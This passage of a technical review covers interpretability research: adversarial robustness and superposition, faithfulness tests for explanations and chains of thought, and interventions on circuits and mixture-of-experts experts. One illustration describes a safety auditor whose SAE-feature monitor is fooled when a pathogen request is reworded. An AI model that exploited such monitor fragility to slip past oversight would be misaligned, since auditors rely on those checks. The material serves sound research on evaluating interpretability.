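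Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the evidence from ResNet18 depends on proxies, and that they could not change the model's superposition directly to see whether its robustness changed as a result.

Adversarial training could reduce superposition by discarding features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in the same kind of toy network. The data had 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. At every sparsity level tested, the robust network dropped all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped no features, so weakness alone does not explain why the robust network dropped the weak ones.

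But the experiment's design made this outcome likely. By the paper's formula, the attacks on this dataset were roughly 1 in size, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or fake any weak feature. The experiment shows that a network may discard features an attack can overwhelm, but not that the vulnerable features of real networks are weak in this sense. Elimadi also leaves open whether less superposition would make real models easier to interpret.

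### When robust models use more features

The strongest evidence against a general reduction comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated what share *pᵢ* of the total activation went to each SAE feature. The effective number of features is

*F* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*).

If four features have equal shares, *F* is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6, since the network depends mostly on one feature. The amount of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons.

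Adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

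Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one that is short of capacity has to drop features. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has far more classes than CIFAR-10, so a ResNet of similar size would have less spare capacity on ImageNet. The two studies also measured different things. Reconstruction error indicates how well a fixed number of active SAE features captures a layer, while *F* indicates how evenly the layer's activity is spread across the features.

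Robust training sometimes increases the number of features, which is a problem for the simple account that robust models look interpretable only because they have fewer features. Bereska and colleagues mention that the new features may be closer to human concepts, or that interpretability may improve only where features are lost. They did not measure interpretability, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

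Both studies rely on SAEs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) repeats a warning from a survey by Shi and colleagues that accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features or that the network uses them. A better test of the link between robustness and transparency would be to look for the components that produce a behaviour.

### The same language model, trained twice

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) ran such a test on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training seven copies of the published model, one normally and six adversarially. All seven were trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order.

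The attacks shifted the tokens' embeddings. For each token, an algorithm took ten steps to find a damaging shift, which for the main robust model could be at most 10% of the average embedding's length. Half of that model's training objective came from attacked text and half from clean text. After training, an attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the robust model and by 1.64 in the ordinary one.

Comparing the insides of two models is fair only if both can do the task. The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the correct name. Each model chose the right name on at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts.

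Elimadi first trained SAEs on the values entering the eighth of the model's twelve layers. The SAE for the robust model had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error, a result that held across three training runs of each SAE. At the positions that matter for the task, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. It takes 276 features to account for 90% of the estimated effect on the answer in the robust model, compared with 343 in the ordinary one.

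Elimadi next looked for the circuit behind the behaviour. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward networks, and Elimadi's graph of the model has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Elimadi ranked the edges by importance using a fast approximation to activation patching, then kept the top *k* and replaced the values on all the others with values from a prompt in which the names were swapped.

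In this kind of experiment, faithfulness means how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces:

*F*(*k*) = (*Y*circuit − *Y*swapped) / (*Y*clean − *Y*swapped).

*Y* is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. If *Y* is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the swapped one and 2.8 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%. The table gives the smallest number of edges, among the sizes Elimadi tested, that reached each faithfulness level.

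| Faithfulness reached | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed more edges to reproduce 70% of the behaviour, the same number for 85%, a quarter as many for 90% and an eighth as many for 95%. Elimadi does not count a set of edges as a circuit if it reproduces less than 85% of the behaviour, so by that standard the robust model's circuit was never larger.

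This result is impressive because nothing in the training objective rewarded interpretability. It also held up in further comparisons. Four of the six robust models passed a check that their robustness was not limited to weak attacks, and all four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%. In a new pair of models trained on a different collection of web text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%, while the other needed 4,000 and 8,000.

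The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. With 1,000 edges, the ordinary model's circuit reached 87% faithfulness and the robust model's reached 91%, so a small difference put them on opposite sides of the 90% threshold. The ordinary model's circuit then improved very slowly, reaching only 91% with 8,000 edges, which is why it needed so many edges to pass 95%.

The robust model's faithfulness also fell and then rose as edges were added, from 97% with 2,000 edges to 92% with 4,000 and 98% with 8,000. If faithfulness had to be above 95% at a given size and at every larger size tested, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary model 16,000. The robust model's advantage at 95% would then be twofold instead of eightfold, but its advantage at 90% would still be fourfold.

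Elimadi trained each model once and searched for circuits on a single set of 200 prompts, without estimating how much the counts would vary on other prompts. The counts also depend on the search method, which is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit or the only one.

A second task shows why matching ability matters. The models were given a sentence that mentions the year something started, and had to give a higher probability to later years than to earlier ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the ordinary model scored 0.67 and the robust model 0.44. The robust model again had fewer active SAE features, 360 against 563, but this may just reflect its weaker ability at the task. Elimadi therefore does not use this task as evidence for the main claim.

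The experiment also suggests another reading of Gorton and Lewis's result. In the robust GPT-2 models, the variation in internal values was more concentrated in the leading directions, which could make the values easier for an SAE to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before. A lower reconstruction error may therefore indicate simpler representations without showing that superposition has fallen.

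### Reading transparency off a robustness score

These results compare versions of the same model that researchers trained in different ways. However, someone who tests a finished model with synonyms and finds stable answers doesn't know why they are stable.

Even among Elimadi's closely related models, the robustness score was a poor guide to their other properties. Two of the robust models had almost the same score, with an attack raising the loss by 0.494 in one and 0.495 in the other, although they had been trained against attacks of different sizes and with different weight on attacked text.

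| | Model trained on smaller attacks, more weight | Model trained on larger attacks, less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added by an attack | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| SAE reconstruction error (ordinary model: 1.153) | 1.143 | 1.124 |
| Edges needed for 90% faithfulness | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Reconstruction error improved about three times as much in the second model as in the first, yet the second model's circuit needed more edges. The edge counts are coarse and each model comes from one training run, so the difference in circuit size may not be reliable. But if robustness measured transparency, the two models should be equally transparent. Instead, which one appears easier to analyse depends on the measure used.

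The kind of robustness matters too. Elimadi trained and tested the models with continuous shifts to embeddings rather than changes in wording. The paper does not report whether the robust models' answers or circuits were more stable when a word was replaced with a synonym. We therefore can't infer from these results what stability under synonyms implies about a model's circuits, even in GPT-2 Small.

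The experiment measured how much of the network a researcher would have to explain, but no one tried to interpret the circuits or tested whether an explanation could predict the model's answers. A circuit of 1,000 edges should be less work to study than one of 4,000, but it is still far more than a person can keep in mind, and someone would have to interpret the vector that each edge carries.

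## Perturbing the explanation or its input

Explanations can also be stable or unstable. Suppose a method highlights the words behind a model's answer, and the highlights change completely when someone fixes a typo. Most people would trust the highlights less, even if the answer stayed the same. But an accurate explanation sometimes has to change, as with the model that combined the twin networks.

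### Sensitivity and infidelity

Many explanation methods give each part of the input a score for how much it matters to the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed one measure of how stable these scores are and another of how well they match the model. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for the input *x*, and let Φ(*x*) be the list of scores. Explanation sensitivity is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by a distance of at most *r*:

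SENS(*x*) = max over ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r* of ‖Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)‖.

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict what the model does when the input changes substantially. The experimenter subtracts a random perturbation *I* from the input and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the scores imply:

INFD(*x*) = average over *I* of [*I* · Φ(*x*) − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]².

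The product *I* · Φ(*x*) is the change in each part of the input multiplied by that part's score, summed over all parts. Low values are better on both measures, unlike route sensitivity, which should be high.

For example, suppose a model returns the larger of two numbers, and a perturbation lowers either number by 1 with equal probability. For the input (3, 1), lowering the first number changes the output by 1 and lowering the second changes nothing, so the scores (1, 0) predict both effects and have zero infidelity. For the input (1, 3), the accurate scores are (0, 1).

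An explainer that returns (1, 0) for every input has zero sensitivity, which is the best possible value. It is right about (3, 1), but for (1, 3) it is wrong by 1 about both perturbations, so its infidelity is 1. The accurate explainer has worse sensitivity because its scores change by 1.41 between the two inputs. They change because the model has switched from one number to the other, which a constant explanation would hide.

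Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has the best possible sensitivity but is useless. They argue that reducing sensitivity is still worthwhile if infidelity does not rise. One way is to average the scores over many noisy copies of the input. If the scores for neighbouring inputs are wrong in different directions, the errors partly cancel, and the average is more accurate as long as the model itself changes much less than the scores do. On handwritten digits, averaging cut the sensitivity of a plain gradient explanation from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Averaging did not worsen either measure for any of the methods and image collections they tested.

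Removing noise from an explanation can therefore make it more faithful, but Yeh and colleagues' results also show that the most stable explanation need not be the most faithful. On ImageNet photographs, the method with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest sensitivity (1.33), while the most stable method had a sensitivity of 0.41 and an infidelity of 0.15. The comparison favours the first method on infidelity because its scores are calculated to minimise that measure, but its advantage did not depend on stability.

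An explanation should also change when the model changes. Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random weights and compared the gradient explanations before and after. When they ignored the signs of the scores, as many visualisations do, the rank correlation between the two sets of explanations was 0.57, compared with 0.17 when they included the signs. Much of the unsigned explanations' appearance therefore came from something other than what the last layer had learned.

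### Robustness equivalence

A written explanation has no scores to compare with the output, so it needs a different test. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained a small language model, T5-Base, to write an answer followed by an explanation. They worried that such a model could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as separate skills.

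Their test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the input embeddings and raises its variance step by step. If the answer and the explanation depend on the same process, they should start to fail at about the same noise level. There are four possible results:

| | Explanation holds | Explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer holds** | Consistent with a shared process | Evidence against a strong link |
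| **Answer fails** | Evidence against a strong link | Consistent with a shared process |

One of their questions is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". With no noise, the model's answer was "have fun", and its explanation was that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do. At a noise variance of 10, the answer was the same, and the reworded explanation, that eating a hamburger with friends is fun, still supported it. At a variance of 20, the model no longer gave one of the options, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

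To measure the quality of explanations across a dataset, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and an explanation. The quality score is the difference in their accuracy. On one set of commonsense questions, the original model's accuracy fell most between variances of 15 and 20, and the quality of its explanations was lowest at 20. The other two datasets gave similar results, so the researchers concluded that the model passed.

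A faithful explanation must pass this test because it describes the process that produced the answer. If noise changes the answer from "have fun" to "indigestion" but the explanation is still that people want to have fun, the explanation can't describe what produced the new answer. A changed explanation with an unchanged answer is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because noise that garbles a full sentence can be too weak to change an answer that the model scored well above the alternatives.

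Passing the test is not enough to show that the explanation reflects how the model chose its answer, because separate processes could produce the two and still fail together when their shared input is damaged. The model might choose "have fun" because it has learned to associate "friends" with "fun", and then write a standard sentence about enjoying a meal. Noise that hides the word "friends" would ruin both the answer and the explanation, even though the explanation never mentioned the association.

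The averages can also be the same whether or not changes in the answers and explanations are linked. Suppose that at some noise level 40 of 100 answers change and 40 of 100 explanations become useless. With a perfect link, both happen on the same 40 questions. If the two are independent, both happen on about 16 questions, neither on about 36, and only one on the other 48. Wiegreffe and colleagues define the four results for individual outputs but base their conclusion mainly on averages over each dataset.

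Their quality score is also limited because it rewards explanations that point to the correct answer, even when the model gave a different one. Before they added noise, the model's explanations lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions by about six points, whereas explanations written by people raised it by 21. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would also lower the score, so this drop does not show that the model's explanations were unfaithful. The noise curves therefore track helpfulness more directly than faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as checking only properties that are necessary for faithfulness.

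### The case for robust explanations

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper with no experiments of its own, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness and faithfulness are more closely connected than this. They think an interpretation that holds up across different inputs and repeated analyses should help researchers find causally faithful explanations.

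Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine. In the training data for this example, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the interpretation that the neuron detects doctors fits as well as the interpretation that it detects men. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias.

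Testing the neuron on more varied sentences can distinguish between the two interpretations. If it fires for male nurses but not for female doctors, the claim that it detects doctors is false, while the claim that it detects men has passed a test it could have failed. The best argument for using robustness as a guide to faithfulness is that a false interpretation often fits only a narrow setting, so each new setting is a chance to rule it out.

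The argument depends on which inputs the experimenter varies. Replacing "lost" with "misplaced" wouldn't rule out either interpretation, so the useful inputs are those on which their predictions differ. An interpretation that passes this test not only stays the same but also correctly predicts when the neuron will fire and when it won't.

Lee and colleagues partly accept this. They consider falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation, which must also make correct predictions about new situations. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs, currently meets all three standards.

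### Robust models with less faithful explanations

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that robust models do not have more faithful explanations than other models. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added misleading shortcuts to the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the right class. They counted a model as robust if it stayed accurate when the shortcuts no longer matched the class.

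They compared several ways of discouraging the shortcuts. One trained the model on the clothing with the background removed. Others penalised the model when its gradient explanation highlighted anything outside the clothing. They then measured three things:

- robustness, as accuracy with random shortcuts;
- plausibility, as the share of an explanation's importance scores that fell on the clothing;
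- fidelity, as whether changing the parts of the image that an explanation ranked highest affected the output sooner than changing the rest.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that training on the clothing alone improved robustness most clearly, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. When the background was a strong shortcut, this training made a ResNet18 classifier more accurate on the shifted test and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods they tried. Penalising explanations directly raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6, and it improved fidelity only in some settings.

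If a model relies on the coloured square, an explanation that highlights the square is faithful, even though it looks wrong to a person. If training then moves the explanation to the clothing faster than it changes what the model relies on, the explanation looks better but becomes less accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that this happened in one case where robustness, reliance on the clothing and plausibility all improved while fidelity fell.

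This only partly answers Lee and colleagues, who were writing about the robustness of an interpretation, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues varied the robustness of the model. It is direct evidence against inferring from a model's robustness that its explanations are faithful. The evidence comes from synthetic images, though, and fidelity improved more often in a second architecture, a vision transformer. The fidelity score also depends on how the experimenter alters the highlighted parts.

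### Replacement networks under rewording

Research on language models tests more directly whether interpretations are robust. Researchers often explain a model through a replacement network, which imitates part of the model with a few active, labelled features. SAEs are one kind, and transcoders, which imitate the output of a layer's feed-forward network, are another.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested nine sets of published replacement networks for models from five families. They reworded sentences by replacing one word with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, replacing every content word before a target word, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features before and after rewording. This index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one,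 so two sets of 20 that share 15 features score 15/25, or 0.6.

Averaged over layers, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 after one synonym substitution, or roughly 11 to 18 shared features. After a full rephrasing, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared features. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise match the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable of the nine. The transcoder for the same model was much more stable, and its worst-layer overlaps were 0.70 after one synonym substitution and 0.38 after a full rephrasing.

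In their illustration, a safety auditor reads the features active on a request about "culture". With the original wording, the features describe growing a pathogen, and the auditor blocks the request. After a small change in wording, the features describe workplace culture, and the auditor allows it.

The features may have changed because the model's computation changed. Replacing a single word altered the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and some WordNet synonyms probably change the meaning. In those cases, a faithful explanation should change too. Low overlap therefore shows that the interpretation is unstable, but not whether the instability comes from the replacement network or the model.

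A high overlap would not be conclusive either. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network with such large built-in biases that the same harmless features are active for every input. Its overlap is always 1, whatever the model does. This network is another constant explainer, and it would reassure an auditor about an unsafe model.

They therefore check how closely the replacement network imitates the model before they rely on the overlap. For a transcoder TC that stands in for a feed-forward network MLP, the condition is

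‖MLP(*h*) − TC(*h*)‖∞ ≤ δ for every *h* in 𝓗.

The left side is the largest error in any single number of the output. The region 𝓗 contains the hidden states produced by the reworded sentences and everything between them. A program called a verifier proves an upper limit on the largest error over the whole region, including untested points. An attack that searches for bad cases gives a lower limit. For an SAE, the condition compares the hidden state with its reconstruction.

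Ladner and Althoff can certify such limits for one layer at a time. In GPT-2, both limits generally rose in later layers, so the replacement networks really were less accurate there. Retraining the layer-6 SAE with the verifier's error in the training objective cut the certified error by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive rewording, which they attribute to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

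They cannot yet certify a whole model. Each layer's guarantee covers only a limited region of inputs, so certifying the whole model requires everything the previous layer might produce to fall inside that region. For the layer-6 SAE, the region is about five times too small.

Even a full certificate would prove only that the replacement network and the model produce nearly the same numbers. He and colleagues' twin networks show that matching outputs can come from different computations, so the certificate would not establish that the two share a mechanism. It also would not show that the features are labeled correctly. Ladner and Althoff note that an accurate replacement network might still lack a feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

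### Damaging a chain of thought

A chain of thought is both an explanation for the reader and part of the model's input as it writes the answer. A stable answer can therefore be evidence against the explanation. If an experimenter damages the written steps and the answer stays the same, the steps may not have produced it.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested nine models on maths, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. The experimenters cut off each model's own chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text before the cut. In most conditions, they altered only the last remaining step:

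| Kind of change | What the experimenters did |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Had another model write one step, or paraphrased the whole chain so far |
| Noise | Inserted random characters, or substituted a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or substituted the start of an unrelated chain |

The model then continued from the damaged chain eight times and counted as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered nearly perfectly in most conditions. Larger models did better, and damage did more harm early in the chain than late.

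The experimenters argue that the models detected the damage and repaired it. Noise and misleading changes often triggered expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and could make chains more than 200% longer. We would not expect this from a model that ignored the written text. Damage also did more harm when it came early and left fewer correct steps, which suggests that those steps helped.

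Paraphrasing the chains unexpectedly lowered accuracy, although it was meant to preserve their content and the experimenters checked 100 examples by hand. It also removed expressions of doubt and made the chains shorter. The models therefore depended partly on features of the text that a reader looking for the argument would probably skip.

The experiment still can't show how much the original steps mattered. The models could write unlimited new text, so some may have recovered the answer by solving the problem again from the beginning, without using the earlier steps.

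Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed this possibility in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* by making models answer immediately. They altered each model's own completed chain, gave it back to the model, and added the words "Thus, the answer is". With no chain at all, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition when it could write freely, and none when it had to answer immediately. The table shows forced answers from another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the same competition.

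| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full chain | 91.3% |
| The chain with its lines in random order | 90.9% |
| The chain with the final answer masked wherever it appeared | 73.3% |
| The same, with the lines in random order | 71.3% |
| The chain with all letters masked | 96.0% |
| The chain with all digits masked, including those in the answer | 0.0% |
| No chain | 4.0% |

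The model used the chain, since it scored only 4% without one. But it did not need the order of the lines or the prose connecting the calculations, which make the chain readable as an argument. A person who followed the chain from premise to conclusion would therefore misunderstand how the model used it to produce the final answer.

This is partly because the chains usually contain the answer. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, the numerals stand for *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, so *b* + 7 must divide 56, which leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49. The chain derives these and gives the answer, 70, several times. Shuffling the lines does not hide it. Masking every "70" still leaves "21+49", so the model can recover the answer with one addition. This may be why the model got 73% right with the answers masked.

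Copying the most frequent answer can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. They suggest that the model checks which answer fits the calculations, but they call this speculative.

Their summary understates how much line order matters. They say that shuffling lines lowers performance by less than 0.5 percentage points across all three models and all three kinds of task. But their results show drops of 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points on programming problems, and one model dropped 2.5 points on science questions. Order may matter more in programming because the answer is itself a sequence of lines.

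The experiment also covers only the last stage, in which a model extracts an answer from a finished chain. The model wrote the original chain in order, and each step may have depended on the ones before it. Being able to extract the answer from a shuffled chain does not show that the model could have written the steps in any order. Even when forced to answer immediately, the model could still reconstruct the argument internally.

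Other researchers treat stability under reordering as a warning sign. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) examines methods that generate several answers and choose the one the model is most confident in. These methods chose about as well after the experimenters shuffled the reasoning steps. The paper takes this as evidence that confidence does not capture how the steps depend on each other.

*CRoS* (2026) turns the same idea into a reward for training. It shuffles the steps of a chain several times and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. A larger drop counts as evidence that the chain influenced the answer. But some correct steps do not depend on each other. In the problem about number bases, for example, a model can check 21 and 49 in either order. A chain made up mostly of such steps would get a low score even if the model used every one of them.

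## Intervening on circuits and experts

A perturbation test can show that a model's route and answer both stay the same when the wording changes, but not that the route causes the answer, because both might depend on something else, such as the hidden state. In an intervention, the experimenter keeps the input fixed and changes the route or another part of the model. If the answer changes, that part affects it. If the answer stays the same, either the part doesn't matter for this input or the rest of the model compensated for the change.

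### An interchange intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention is activation patching with values from a different input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied it to questions that take two steps to answer. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the correct answer, Scar. Suppose the hypothesis is that 12 particular neurons help determine which of the two characters the model names. The test goes as follows:

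1. Run the model on the two-step question and record its margin, which is how much higher it scores "Scar" than "Simba".
2. Run it on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and save the values of the 12 neurons at the last token.
3. Run the two-step question again, but overwrite the 12 neurons with the saved values and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
4. Record the new margin and the new answer.

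The hypothesis predicts that the margin will become negative and the model will answer "Simba". If the model still answers "Scar", the prediction has failed. The hypothesis would also be in doubt if patching 12 random neurons had the same effect, because the effect would not be specific to the chosen neurons.

The model, Qwen3-1.7B, switched to "Simba". Across three small models and up to 11 questions each, patching made the answer begin with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never reversed the margin. Yavuz had selected the neurons partly by measuring their effect on these same questions, so some success was likely. The effect also carried over to reworded questions, which is a fairer test.

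In another control, Yavuz patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, which typically removed 85–92% of the original margin. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar" and doesn't require information about Simba, so Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer.

### When two interventions disagree

The conclusion can also depend on which values the experimenter substitutes for the original ones. In another experiment, Yavuz had the model Qwen3-0.6B answer 10 two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero (zero ablation) cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on 10 new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions (resampling), the margin barely changed.

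The two results are compatible because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, whereas resampling replaced it with an almost identical one. The neurons affect the answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about the particular question.

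This can mislead anyone who combines a robustness test with an intervention. The neurons' values would probably stay stable when a question was reworded, and zero ablation would show that they affect the answer, so a researcher could easily conclude that they represent the question's meaning. An expert that processes every token could mislead in the same way. To catch the mistake, the experimenter has to swap in values from an input with a different meaning.

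### Steering and blocking experts

An experimenter can also swap routes, for example by sending the word "bank" in a sentence about money through the experts that the model used for it in a sentence about a river. If the route determines which sense the model uses, its predictions should shift from words about money towards words about rivers. In a similar test, Yordanov and colleagues forced one sentence's routing onto a reworded version, which removed little of the difference between the outputs.

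*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes more direct interventions on experts in a small language model with 76–84 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 experts, each of which can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to a token's hidden state. The researchers labelled experts by the words their vectors make more likely. For example, they labelled one expert as temporal because its vector makes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier" more likely.

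This model's router compares tokens and experts by angle, as Ternovtsii and Bilak's anchor router does. The researchers steered a token by moving its position in the router's 64-dimensional space towards the position of a chosen expert. They also blocked experts and rewrote their output vectors. The percentages in the table are relative changes in the probability of words from the expert's category.

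| Intervention | Effect on words in the category |
|---|---|
| Steer towards a temporal expert | Median rise of 321%, with a rise on 43 of 44 prompts |
| Steer towards a geographic expert | Median rise of 56%, with a rise on 90% of 39 prompts |
| Block a temporal expert | Fall of 34% |
| Block a geographic expert | Fall of 23% |
| Block a number expert or an expert for words such as "moreover" | Almost none |
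| Rewrite a geographic expert's output vector | Fall of 46%, with no change on control prompts |

Blocking is better evidence of an expert's normal role than steering, because steering can send tokens to experts they would never otherwise use. Blocking had almost no effect for two of the four experts tested, which the researchers attribute to the model rarely using those experts on the test prompts.

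The control for the blocking experiment is weak. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but each token uses only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts, so a random expert was usually inactive. Blocking a different active expert would be more informative.

The researchers also steered a model with an ordinary linear router by adding a constant to one expert's score. Geographic words rose by up to 293%, which shows that steering doesn't require a router that people can read. In the corresponding test of the angle-based router, temporal words rose by up to 107%, but the two figures don't show which router is easier to control because they concern different categories. The researchers could find an expert by its position in the angle-based router, but with the linear router they had to run prompts and see which experts became active.

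These experiments support the labels as descriptions of what the experts do to the output. They provide less evidence that the router selects experts based on the input's meaning. An expert whose vector favours "before" and "after" will tend to make those words more likely whenever it is selected, whatever the reason. The interventions did not test whether synonyms reach the same expert. The researchers also judged only about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, so the labels cover a minority of the model.

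### Swapping experts for the same token

Another way to intervene is to keep the token and change only which experts process it. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using correct solutions to hard maths problems. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router normally sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. For each token, they sampled 32 other sets of eight from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, ran the rest of the model with each set, and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

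They sorted tokens into confident (above 90%), ambiguous (50–90%) and fragile (50% or less), based on the average probability under the alternative sets. The table gives the results for the final layer.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability of the next token with the usual experts | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set tried | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
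| How often the usual set was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

For almost four-fifths of tokens, the choice of experts in this layer made little difference to the prediction. If swapping in a synonym leaves such a token's route unchanged, the unchanged route is probably not why the answer stays the same, because a different route would have led to the same answer. This conclusion applies only to changes in one layer at a time, and the alternative sets of experts often overlapped with the usual set.

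The choice of experts matters much more for fragile tokens. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative for these tokens, because its set was the best of the 33 less often than the 3% expected by chance. But its set ranked in the top ten 37% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance, so it looks mediocre rather than bad. The best set also tends to look good partly by luck, because Yoon and colleagues chose it after seeing which token came next.

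To test whether a router could learn to choose better, they retrained only the final layer's router to prefer the sets that had worked better. Two models then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts, so the router seems able to recover at least some of the missed probability. But on one set of solutions, the average probability for fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0% with the new router, although slightly different tokens counted as fragile.

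Yoon and colleagues point out that a router can consistently send the same types of token to the same experts and still choose poorly when the choice matters. Their scores measure how useful a route is for predicting the next token, not what the experts compute or whether the better routes follow meaning more closely.

### Many explanations can pass the same test

Even a successful intervention may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

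There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

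If both algorithms treat any input above 0.5 as 1, they always respond to input noise the same way, so a robustness test can't distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues examined the network's internals but could not determine which algorithm it used. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its inputs, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

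A single neuron can have several valid readings. Suppose a neuron's value is A + B, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if an observer counts values above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5. The neighbouring neurons rule out some combinations of readings, but many remain.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, in 159 different placements altogether. Under He and colleagues' theory, a test that two mechanisms pass equally well provides no information for choosing between them.

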